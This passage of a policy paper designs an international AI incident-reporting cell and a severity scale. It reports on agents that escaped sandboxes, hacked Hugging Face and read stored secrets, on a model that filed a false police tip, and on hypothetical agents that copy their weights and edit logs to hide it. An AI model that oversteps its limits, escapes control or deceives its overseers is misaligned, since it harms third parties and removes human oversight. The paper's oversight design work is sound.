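The more important duty for frontier models is in Article 55, which has applied since August 2025. It requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident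 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The code also allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure and ten for a death.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers theft of model weights or loss of control, but only if it causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

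New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses much the same definition but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also advanced a frontier safety bill (Lehane, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, July 2026).

The OECD's common reporting framework is a voluntary form with 29 fields, seven of which are compulsory for anyone who uses it. It sets no deadline. Its main value to the forum is that it would let countries exchange reports without first agreeing on identical laws.

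Suppose a developer sells a model in Europe and the United States and also uses it internally as a coding agent. The agent copies the model's weights to an outside server that the developer rents. Staff find the copy after nine hours and delete it. Nobody is hurt, and no outsider has downloaded the copy. In a second version, the agent also edits the developer's logs to hide the copy.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Agent copies the weights | Agent also edits the logs |
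|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Main high-risk rules delayed | No report | No report |
| EU code of practice | Applies to signatories | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No report | Report within 15 days if catastrophic risk has materially increased |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No report | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition |
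| OECD framework | Voluntary | Hazard; no deadline | Hazard; no deadline |

The developer might therefore have to inform EU authorities but not California's, even if the server was in California. Similarly, GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the July break-in, while California officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California's definition depends so heavily on death and injury that a very capable agent can break into another company without meeting it.

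### Who reports, and to whom

The developer usually understands the model best, but the company using it sees the damage first. Participants at the Athens Roundtable noted that confidentiality clauses often prevent the two from seeing each other's data, so each can blame the other. The forum should require whichever of them learns of an incident first to report it without waiting to establish the cause, and then require the other to add what it knows.

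Open-weight models need a different reporting arrangement because the developer cannot see what people do with them. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers of a computer worm that used publicly available models running on local machines and changed its strategy as it spread. If criminals released such a worm, the first useful report would probably come from a victim, a security company or an internet provider. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) favours combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports, which would suit this case.

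A charter without treaty force cannot oblige companies to report incidents, so members would have to write the duty into national law. Companies should report the technical details to a national contact point, which forwards the report to the cell, and send the cell a short notice at the same time. Reporting only through the national contact point would be simpler, but a government could withhold a report that embarrassed a leading company or exposed a weakness its spies were using.

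If the United States rejects this for its own developers, the cell should accept a notice from the US government instead, within the same deadline. The incident notifications that Bessent and He discussed would also be useful, but a bilateral channel would leave every other country uninformed.

A member could make its safety institute the national contact that receives and interprets reports, and have a separate regulator enforce the duty to file them. According to The Future Society's summary, safety institutes depend on good relations with developers, who give them access to models voluntarily, and a power to punish would damage those relations. Regulators can punish but often lack the expertise to understand a report.

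### The nuclear event scale

The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Level 0 is a deviation with no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

Experts rate an event on its effects on people and the environment, the loss of barriers and control inside the facility, and the failure of defence in depth (the layers of safeguards that stop one fault from becoming an accident). The event gets the highest of its three ratings. An event that only weakened the safeguards cannot go above level 3, so the scale includes near misses but ranks them below disasters.

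Japan's nuclear regulator provisionally rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) on 12 March 2011, the day after the earthquake and tsunami. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the maximum, on 12 April, after estimating how much radioactive material had escaped. Anyone who needed the final rating before acting would have had to wait a month. Governments' duty to warn one another about nuclear accidents comes from a separate 1986 convention, and INES mainly helps them explain events to the public.

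An AI incident scale that sets reporting deadlines therefore has to work with provisional ratings. The time limit should run from when an employee first has good reason to suspect an incident, and the company should report the level that seems most likely at the time. It could correct the level later without penalty if it had acted in good faith.

### A draft scale for AI

The AI scale could adapt the three nuclear criteria, rating each event on harm, control over the model, and remaining safeguards. The highest of the three ratings would count, as with INES, and a failure of safeguards alone could not take an event above level 2.

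| Level | What has happened | Invented example | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anomaly | A safeguard failed, but at least two others held | An agent ignores an instruction not to contact a server; the firewall blocks it, and the server needs a password anyway | Voluntary monthly summary |
| 2. Near miss | One safeguard, or luck, prevented an incident | An engineer happens to see an agent starting to upload its weights and disconnects it | 7 days |
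| 3. Incident | A model escaped its limits or caused limited harm, and its developer regained control | An agent copies its weights to an outside server, and staff delete them after nine hours | 72 hours |
| 4. Serious incident | Someone died, an essential service failed, or a dangerous model is outside its developer's control | Criminals use an agent to shut down a hospital network for a week | 24 hours |
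| 5. Emergency | Many people have died, or serious harm is spreading across borders | Copies of an agent disable power stations in three countries and reinstall themselves after removal | 1 hour, by phone |

The level 3 deadline matches New York's 72 hours, and the level 4 deadline matches California's 24 hours for imminent danger. The first report could consist of the OECD's seven compulsory fields, the provisional level and whether the event is still going on, because a longer form would be hard to complete in an hour. The July break-in would probably have been level 4 while the agents were active and level 3 once OpenAI had stopped them.

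The scale cannot be as precise as the nuclear scale it is modelled on. Experts can convert releases of different radioactive substances into an equivalent amount of iodine-131, but they have no common unit for a death, a stolen medical database and a lost vote. California's law implicitly treats more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and over $1 billion in damage as equally serious, which is a political choice. The council should set a separate figure for each kind of harm and not claim that level 4 is ten times as bad as level 3.

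A flawed model can also spread, because someone can copy its weights thousands of times and every copy has the same flaw. A damaged reactor stays where it is, and its radioactive material gradually decays. A fault that causes serious harm in one conversation in ten million might never appear in testing, but it would cause about five such harms a day in a model that handles 50 million conversations daily.

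The rating should therefore account for how many copies are running and whether the developer can correct them. An event could move up one level if the fault exists in widely used copies that nobody can recall. Under this rule, a level 3 fault in an online chatbot might stay at level 3 because the developer can fix it overnight, while the same fault in a popular open-weight model would become level 4.

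INES also excludes malicious acts, which nuclear security rules cover separately. The AI scale should include them, because it may be unclear at first whether an agent acted on its own or a criminal was directing it.

### When the deadline really starts

OpenAI introduced its own disclosure process on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Fried and Sabin (2026) explain in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a suspected case for review. The company publishes a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve third parties, take longer.

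This is more open than California's law requires for many of the same events. But OpenAI decides which track each case goes on, and the cases most likely to affect other companies have no fixed deadline. The earliest of the six incidents it disclosed dated from the previous October, about 11 months earlier.

The Next Web describes a related problem with another event, which OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about for weeks. OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, but it saw this event as a research finding. The company said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, and The Next Web replied that it had signed one, the EU code. Both have a point. OpenAI did sign the code, but the code's deadlines depend on serious harm or a security breach, and a model that deceives its developer may cause neither. The forum's rules should base the deadline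 on what the model did, regardless of which department is investigating it.

### Why companies keep quiet

A report can give a victim evidence for a lawsuit, reveal a training method to competitors and frighten customers. The Future Society adds that companies may avoid sharing safety information with one another for fear of breaking antitrust law. The decision is partly a matter of cost. A company that considers only money will report an incident if

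$$C_r < p\,(C_d + F)$$

where *C*<sub>r</sub> is the cost of reporting, *p* is the chance that outsiders discover a concealed incident, *C*<sub>d</sub> is the damage from discovery and *F* is the fine for concealment. Suppose reporting costs $20 million, discovery would also cost $20 million before any fine, and the chance of discovery is 30%. The fine would have to exceed about $47 million to make reporting worthwhile. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $5 million, the company would report even without a fine, because concealment would have an expected cost of $6 million.

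Aviation regulators have reduced the risk of punishment for people who report their own mistakes. In 1976 the space agency NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The EU similarly protects aviation staff who report honest mistakes, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

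A similar waiver for AI developers would be more controversial. A pilot's mistake endangers the pilot as well as the passengers, while a developer may profit from taking risks with other people's computers. The forum should therefore offer protection mainly at levels 1 and 2. Regulators could not use a prompt, honest report at those levels to fine the company, but they could act on evidence they found elsewhere. At level 3 and above, victims would keep their right to sue, and reporting on time would reduce a fine but not prevent it.

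Existing rules offer less than this. Act legal notes that the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that does not stop anyone from using the facts in it. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends protecting companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit, returned in stages if they participate in good faith. A developer might deposit $50 million and recover $5 million a year, though someone would have to audit its records to judge good faith.

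Trade secrets are easier to protect because the cell seldom needs them. It needs to know that an agent escaped through a flaw in a common software tool, but seldom how the developer trained the agent. The report could have a short part for all members and a restricted part for the few specialists who need it. To reduce harm to developers' reputations, the cell could publish level 1 and 2 reports without company names. Otherwise the developer that monitored its models most carefully would report more incidents and appear to have the most dangerous models.

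Companies already exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), its members agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats such as unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but details of how they use the agreement are unclear. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* separates voluntary sharing from formal reporting. The incident cell should do the same, because engineers will share less if every message counts as a legal report. Governments could also protect such exchanges from antitrust claims, as the Future Society recommends, provided the companies discuss only safety, not prices or release dates.

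None of this helps if managers are determined to hide an incident. Under OpenAI's process, an employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can appeal to senior leadership, but those leaders may be the ones who want to withhold the information. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. The Future Society wants broader protection, including a rule that non-disclosure agreements cannot prevent people from reporting hazards.

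The cell should accept reports directly from employees and outside researchers, and members should protect them in national law. Their reports would also raise the expected cost of concealment by making discovery more likely. In the example above, if the chance of discovery rose from 30% to 60%, a fine of just over $13 million would be enough to make reporting worthwhile, even without legal protection for the company.

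## Running the incident cell

A report helps only if someone reads it quickly, works out who is in danger and can reach them at any hour. The incident cell would need about 18 people to do this. It could borrow parts of its procedure from the international systems for epidemics, nuclear accidents and cyberattacks.

### Three systems to borrow from

The International Health Regulations, which bind more than 190 countries, have the clearest timetable. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the government has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). Each country has a contact office that WHO can reach at all times.

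WHO can also follow up reports from doctors or the press, and the government concerned must give a first reply within 24 hours. If the event may be an international emergency, WHO's director-general convenes a committee of outside experts for advice but makes the final decision. The head of the incident cell could likewise consult experts and then decide alone, because one person can decide faster than a committee.

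These rules did not prevent a long delay in 2014. WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in Guinea on 23 March, after the government had notified it, but did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, four and a half months later. By then the affected countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. The rules set deadlines for governments but none for the director-general to convene the experts. The Associated Press later obtained emails in which WHO officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries and harm their economies.

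In 2015, an independent panel that reviewed the response suggested an intermediate level of alert, so that WHO would not have to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring none. The panel also found that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. Such measures give governments a reason to fear a declaration.

The forum's severity scale already has intermediate levels, so the cell should send warnings as soon as an event reaches a given level, without waiting for anyone to declare an emergency. Some warnings will be unnecessary. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic proved milder than many had feared, critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. Private warnings should need much less evidence than public ones, because a mistaken private warning may keep a few engineers up overnight, while a mistaken public one could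 lead companies to shut down services.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna is the best model for daily operations. It supports two 1986 conventions, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on assistance. The centre has specialists on call around the clock, a protected website for exchanging reports, and a register of teams and equipment that states are willing to lend.

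The centre depends heavily on information from the country where an accident happens. During the Fukushima accident in 2011 it mostly passed on official Japanese information, and member states later asked the agency to provide its own analysis of how an emergency might develop. The incident cell should have its own analysts from the start.

The UN's directory of cyber contact points, which opened in May 2024, is much simpler. Each participating government can list a diplomat and a technical expert for others to contact about a serious cyber incident, and the UN's disarmament office checks twice a year that they respond. Nobody at the UN assesses the incident or warns other countries. States discussed the directory at the Global Mechanism's plenary on 23 July 2026, according to UNIDIR.

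### From the first report to the published lessons

The table shows how the cell might handle a level 4 incident, such as an agent that is still active inside another company's systems. The time limits are illustrative and start when the first report arrives.

| Step | What the cell does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | The duty officer confirms receipt and asks whether the event is still going on | 15 minutes |
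| Verify | The officer calls back on a registered number and contacts the other companies involved | 2 hours |
| Grade | The officer gives the event a provisional level | 2 hours |
| Warn | The officer contacts those in immediate danger, then the national contact points | 4 hours |
| Bring in experts | Specialists on call review the evidence with outside experts | 24 hours |
| Escalate | The head of the cell briefs the council's co-chairs, who may use its emergency powers | 24 hours; at once for level 5 |
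| Close | A safety institute confirms that the danger has ended | Weekly review until then |
| Publish | The cell issues a preliminary report, then a final one | 30 days; 12 months |

The officer needs to verify each report because a rival or a criminal could file a false one, perhaps with a cloned voice. If the officer cannot confirm a report within two hours, the cell should still warn the likely victim and mark the warning as unconfirmed.

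*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) suggests that a company follow its first short notice with a fuller report once it has dealt with the incident. Suggested questions for the fuller report include how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the model had, how long detection took and whether anyone had seen similar behaviour before.

The cell may have to regrade an incident and change its choice of experts as it learns more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the July break-in mainly as a security issue and only later as a result of misalignment. Cybersecurity specialists and AI behaviour specialists should therefore both read every report graded level 3 or above.

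An incident can also keep growing after the immediate danger has passed. OpenAI went public about the break-in on 21 July. Two months later it was still reviewing its models' past activity and had notified dozens of third parties, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). In an update on 25 September, OpenAI added that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. The cell could end its emergency response once the agents have stopped, but should keep the case open until the developer has finished looking for other victims.

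The published lessons should be specific enough for other developers to use. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the break-in. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board during the incident. Other developers could check their own evaluations for tasks that may be impossible and give agents an acceptable way to stop trying, and publishing this advice would not help an attacker.

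The Future Society recommends trusted intermediaries that collect sensitive reports from companies and governments and share them in anonymous or combined form, as centres in cybersecurity do. Removing names may not hide the source of a report in frontier AI, because there are so few developers that readers could guess it. The cell could wait until it had similar reports from at least three companies and publish the lessons together, unless a delay would be dangerous.

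### Staff, contact points and exercises

A desk that is always staffed needs between five and six people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person covers 1,600 of them, working 200 eight-hour shifts after leave, illness and training. The cell could have six duty officers, six specialists on call, two engineers for its secure systems, two people for contacts and exercises, a head and a deputy. At the Financial Stability Board's average cost per employee, these 18 people would cost about 6.5 million Swiss francs a year, or 30% of the staff budget for a secretariat of 60.

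A second desk would be safer but would cost about 2 million francs more. A cheaper solution is to let a lone duty officer send private warnings without permission if the supervisor on call does not answer within 15 minutes. The six specialists could cover cybersecurity, biology and AI behaviour in pairs, but each would then be on call every second week. Safety institutes could lend people to share the on-call work. Splitting the team between Geneva and Nairobi would not remove the night shifts, because the two cities are only one or two hours apart.

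Each member should give the cell the phone number of an office that is always staffed, and a second number in a different building. Small states could share an office with their neighbours. If each of 40 contact points had a 90% chance of answering within an hour, on average four would miss the call, and the chance of reaching all 40 would be 1.5%. Giving each an independent, equally reliable backup would raise that chance to about 67%.

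Frontier developers also need contacts, who should have the authority to stop a model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. If the cell's duty officer reached someone without that authority, they would lose time finding a manager who had it.

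Participants in The Future Society's discussion thought many organisations' response plans existed only on paper. Staff forget their training, and new AI capabilities make old procedures obsolete. The nuclear centre runs simple communication tests, partial exercises and, every three to five years, a full-scale exercise with many countries. The cell could run the same three types but would need to do so more often, with monthly test calls at unannounced hours, a partial exercise each quarter and a full one every year.

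A realistic exercise might start on a Saturday, with a victim that does not know whose model is attacking it and a developer that is sure its sandbox is secure. The organisers should also switch off the cell's main communication system for part of the exercise.

The cell cannot assume that a victim's email or chat is safe. In July the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and, according to Axios, read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Each contact point should therefore have a separate phone and a way to prove its identity without relying on the company network.

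The analysts also need an AI model that they can run themselves. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. They analysed the agents' recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days, without sending any stolen credentials outside the company. The cell could lend a similar system to victims that cannot afford one.

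### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July break-in is the best test of the design, because several people had part of the information before anyone put it together.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a cell might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | A report within 72 hours |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff investigated an alert but let the evaluation continue | A second report, which the cell would have linked to the first |
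| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, then resumed its evaluations | Information for the responders about the events in May |
| 9–13 July | Agents entered other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's | Little, if the earlier reports had not stopped the evaluations |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose model was responsible | An urgent question to every frontier developer |
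| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated a new alert and linked its agents to the attack | An earlier discovery of the link |

The reports from May and June would have been the most valuable. In its account, OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Under the forum's draft scale, an agent reaching the internet without permission would already have counted as level 3, so the team that saw it could have reported it without understanding what the agents were planning. If the cell had asked on 5 July about similar events, the responders might have learned of the May observations before they resumed the evaluations.

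The cell's second opportunity would have come when Hugging Face reported the attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Once OpenAI had its own alert, it made the connection in only about a day. If a question from the cell on 16 July had prompted the same search, OpenAI might have known by the 17th. That might have prevented OpenAI's agents from gaining administrator access to one of its research clusters on the 19th.

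This estimate is optimistic. OpenAI's staff could have read Hugging Face's public notice on 16 July, but the company still took four days to find the link. Another general warning might have had no effect, so the cell should ask a named person at each developer to search the logs for particular dates and send a signed answer within 24 hours.

The answers could also reveal related cases. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The public incident monitor's entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), came too late to prompt a search for such cases because it is dated 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role.

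### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

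Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had marked the tip as spam, so the direct harm was small, but that they called the delay unacceptable. A reporting deadline would not have solved the main problem, because it starts only when an employee suspects an incident. But after the Hugging Face break-in, the cell could have asked all developers to review recent evaluations in which models had access to live websites. If Anthropic had finished that review within a month, the police would have known in late August.

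The cell should tell the victim quickly even when the event has a low grade. A prompt warning would keep a detective from wasting days on a false lead or questioning an innocent person. The cell would send the message to the American contact point, which could reach the right police unit.

The cell could also compare this event with others. Anthropic disclosed a second case, in which a model should have stopped before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them. OpenAI has found agents posting unwanted material on outside websites, which it calls "agent spam". None of these events would justify an urgent call to a minister, but together they suggest that developers should test agents on copies of websites. The cell could pass that finding to the cyber working group.

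### The leaked PHP flaws

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws had leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget. By 26 October, attackers had successfully attacked a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks.

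The researchers and PHP's developers followed a practice called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the software's developers privately, the developers prepare a fix, and both agree on a publication date, so the public learns of the flaw when it can install the fix. Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, likewise recommend that organisations work together on ways to limit the damage before they disclose a vulnerability.

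A cell could easily have made the leak more likely by sharing details of the flaws with its members. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 11% with 24 recipients and 63% with 200. Some recipients would also be governments that could use the flaws to break into other countries' systems.

When an AI model finds a security flaw, that is not an AI incident under the forum's definition, since no AI system has caused harm or escaped its limits. National cybersecurity teams already coordinate the disclosure of these flaws, and the cell should leave the technical work to them. The cell could help these teams reach countries where they have no contacts.

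Before the fix is ready, the cell could ask national contact points to have website administrators available at a particular time, without naming the software. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave a week's notice of a critical fix in 2022 without revealing the flaw, but named the library. Naming the software has become riskier, because an attacker who knows which program contains a critical flaw can now use AI to search for the flaw. If the details leak, as they did with PHP, the cell should name the software immediately and pass on any temporary protection the developers recommend.

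### Warning people without a government's consent

A government may want to keep an incident secret to protect a company, an investigation or its own reputation. Under the health regulations, WHO must consult the affected country before sharing a confidential notification, but it does not need the country's agreement. WHO can share the information if, for example, it has declared an emergency or confirmed that the disease has spread internationally. It can also inform the public if news of the event is already out and people need a reliable source.

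The incident cell could use different rules for warning victims, members and the public. It would warn identifiable victims immediately, without asking any government. For a level 4 incident, it would give the affected government two hours to correct mistakes before it warned other members, but the government could not veto the warning. It would warn the public only if the incident was already public, or if people could protect themselves and would be in danger without the warning. In each case, it would leave out the names of the country and the company unless recipients needed them.

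The main objection is that governments will report less if they cannot control what happens next. Under a charter without treaty force, a member could stop cooperating. This risk is real but smaller for AI than for epidemics, because private companies own most of the systems involved. Hugging Face, for example, published its own notice within days. If companies and their employees can report incidents directly, an incident may become known even when a government stays silent.

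National law may be a more practical obstacle. Arnold and Llerena note that some American state laws restrict what agencies can share from companies' assessments of the AI they use internally. The EU AI Act, by contrast, allows the European Commission and member states to make confidentiality agreements with countries outside the EU. Before joining, members would need to check that their agencies can legally send reports to the cell, and change the law if they can't.

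### Whether the cell may investigate

OpenAI commissioned an outside investigation of the July break-in from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Their 91-page report therefore left out the warnings in May and June, and the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network from 14 to 19 July. A company that sets the dates of an investigation can keep its worst decisions out of the report, even unintentionally.

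Public prosecutors and regulators can demand more. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and California's had done the same by early October. But their investigations may lead to penalties, so company lawyers are likely to limit what engineers say. These officials' powers also stop at the border, which would be a problem if the victim and the developer were in different countries.

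Aviation keeps learning from accidents separate from punishing people for them. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send representatives.

The cell could follow this model without the power to enter laboratories, which the United States and China would almost certainly refuse to grant. After an incident at level 4 or above, the country where the harm occurred and the developer's country would jointly appoint investigators, and the cell would add an expert from a third country. The investigators, not the company, would choose the dates the investigation covers. If a government refused to take part, the cell would publish the refusal and a list of the unanswered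 questions.

### Protecting the cell from spies

An intelligence service that obtained the cell's files would learn which models could break into networks, which companies had weak safeguards and who to contact at each of them. International organisations are attractive targets. In November 2012, hackers published the contact details of more than 100 experts, which they had taken from an old server at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

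The cell can best protect sensitive information by collecting less of it. It should never hold model weights, and it seldom needs the details of an unfixed flaw. A developer could keep its full logs on its own premises and let a few investigators read them there. When the cell closed a file, it would delete the sensitive details and keep only the facts it needed to compare incidents.

The cell's staff are a security risk as well as its computers, because governments would lend many of the specialists and some might report back to their own intelligence services. The cell could require two people from different countries to open a restricted file, and keep a record of each access for members to inspect. No specialist should handle a case involving a developer from their own country without a colleague from another country.

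If spies still get in, the cell should have 24 hours, the same limit as for its other urgent work, to tell the companies whose reports were exposed. Developers would be unlikely to report their own break-ins to a cell that hid one.

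## Which tier decides what, and the role of companies

The incident cell can warn people about a dangerous model within hours, but only the developer or a government can switch the model off. The charter should therefore settle in advance who may ask them to do so, and how quickly. The table gives a possible division of powers for this and five other matters, with illustrative time limits.

| Matter | Who proposes | Who decides | Who may object, and by when |
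|---|---|---|---|
| New test | Working group | Working group | Two-thirds of the council can send it back with reasons within 60 days |
| New threshold | Working group | Council; a provisional version applies from day 14 to day 194 | Seven of the twelve members on either side can stop the provisional version within 14 days |
| Emergency warning | Duty officer | Supervisor on call, or the duty officer after 15 minutes without an answer | The affected government has two hours to correct mistakes but no veto |
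| Request to pause a deployment | Head of the cell | Both co-chairs, within 24 hours | A majority of the council can end the pause at any time; it lapses after 14 days unless the council extends it |
| Budget | Secretariat | Council, once a year | Members can propose changes for 60 days before the vote; if it fails, last year's budget continues |
| New working group | Any six members, three from each side | Ministers, at a half-yearly meeting | Existing groups can point out an overlap within 30 days |

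Unless the table gives another rule, the council seeks consensus and, if it can't reach it, decides by a two-thirds majority on each side. The row on thresholds applies only to the CBRN and cyber groups, since the other two groups are advisory.

### Why neither ministers nor experts should decide alone

Ministers would meet only twice a year, so if they had to approve every threshold, a finished threshold would wait three months on average. One request for changes could add another six months. Their deputies would meet monthly but would need written authority to vote, and a government with a frontier developer would have little reason to grant it quickly.

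If the working group decided alone, seven of its twelve voting experts could restrict a product that earns billions of dollars. But the charter has no treaty force, so each government would still have to write the threshold into its own rules. A minister who had no say in the decision could decline and tell voters that foreign experts had overstepped their role. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that fast progress would make it hard for an international body to keep its standards up to date, and listed politicisation among the difficulties facing new AI institutions.

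The forum could treat thresholds like technical updates to tests, which would take effect after 60 days unless the council objected. Thresholds would then not have to wait for a meeting, and governments would still have a chance to stop them. However, a government may stay silent only because nobody in a small ministry has read the technical annex. When the threshold later affects a local company, that government can truthfully say it never agreed. A longer period would give governments more time to read the annex but bring back some of the delay.

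A provisional threshold takes effect before the council votes on it and lapses unless the council adopts it. This lets ministers see how the rule works before they vote. But opponents can let it lapse without publicly arguing against it, and a developer may wait to see whether it lapses.

The council can also agree on emergency powers before it needs them. Chatham House, a British research institute, considers consensus-based forums too slow for an AI crisis, but able to settle common terms and limits beforehand. It recommends that governments prepare powers that take effect automatically under specified conditions, such as the power to demand data quickly or to restrict a system temporarily. Courts and strict transparency rules would guard against misuse.

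Chatham House also wants states to draft agreements before a crisis. Its example is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which was ready years before governments agreed on the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The forum could likewise draft a standard pause request, and members could pass the laws needed to carry it out.

### An invented case, day by day

Suppose the cyber group publishes a threshold for attacks on water plants. If a model takes over a simulated plant at least once in 12 attempts, its developer may offer the model's full cyber abilities only to vetted defenders. The table shows what would happen in this case if each solution were used alone.

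| Day | What happens | Adoption unless the council objects | Provisional threshold | Emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The cyber group publishes the threshold | 60-day period starts | 14-day period starts | Not available |
| 9 | A safety institute finds that a popular closed model succeeds 3 times in 12 | Not in force | Not in force | Not available without an incident |
| 11 | An agent shuts down a city's water pumps. The cell rates the attack level 4, and the developer's logs show that the agent used its model | Not in force | Not in force | The head of the cell asks the co-chairs for a pause |
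| 12 | The co-chairs consider the evidence | Not in force | Not in force | Pause starts |
| 14 | The shorter objection period ends | Not in force | Takes effect | Pause continues |
| 22 | Deputies meet by video, and five Northern members oppose any restriction | Opponents fall short of the 16 votes they need | In force | Opponents block an extension |
| 26 | The pause reaches its time limit | Not in force | In force | Pause lapses |
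| 60 | The longer objection period ends | Takes effect | In force | No restriction |
| 100 | Ministers vote 19–5 for the threshold, with all five opponents from the North | Already in force | Adoption fails; provisional version continues | No restriction |
| 194 | The provisional threshold reaches its time limit | In force | Lapses | No restriction |

Automatic adoption produces a lasting rule, but only 49 days after the attack. The emergency power works the day after the attack but expires after two weeks, with nothing to replace it. The provisional threshold takes effect three days after the attack but has lapsed by day 195, when the model is still just as dangerous and ministers won't meet again for about three months, around day 282.

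The forum could use each method where it works best. Tests would take effect unless the council objected, since a test alone restricts nobody. Thresholds would be provisional at first, and the emergency power would cover the first days after an incident. In this case, the pause would start on day 12 and the provisional threshold would replace it on day 14. To cover the gap after day 194, the group could extend a provisional threshold once, until the next ministerial meeting, if a new test still showed the danger. If the second vote also failed, the threshold would end, because otherwise the experts could keep a rule in force indefinitely against the council's wishes.

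To request a pause, the co-chairs would need both a test result above a published threshold and a matching incident at level 4 or higher, though a level 5 incident alone would be enough. Requiring both makes a false alarm less likely, but the co-chairs could not request a pause on day 9, when an institute already knew what the model could do. The institute should at least warn the developer that day.

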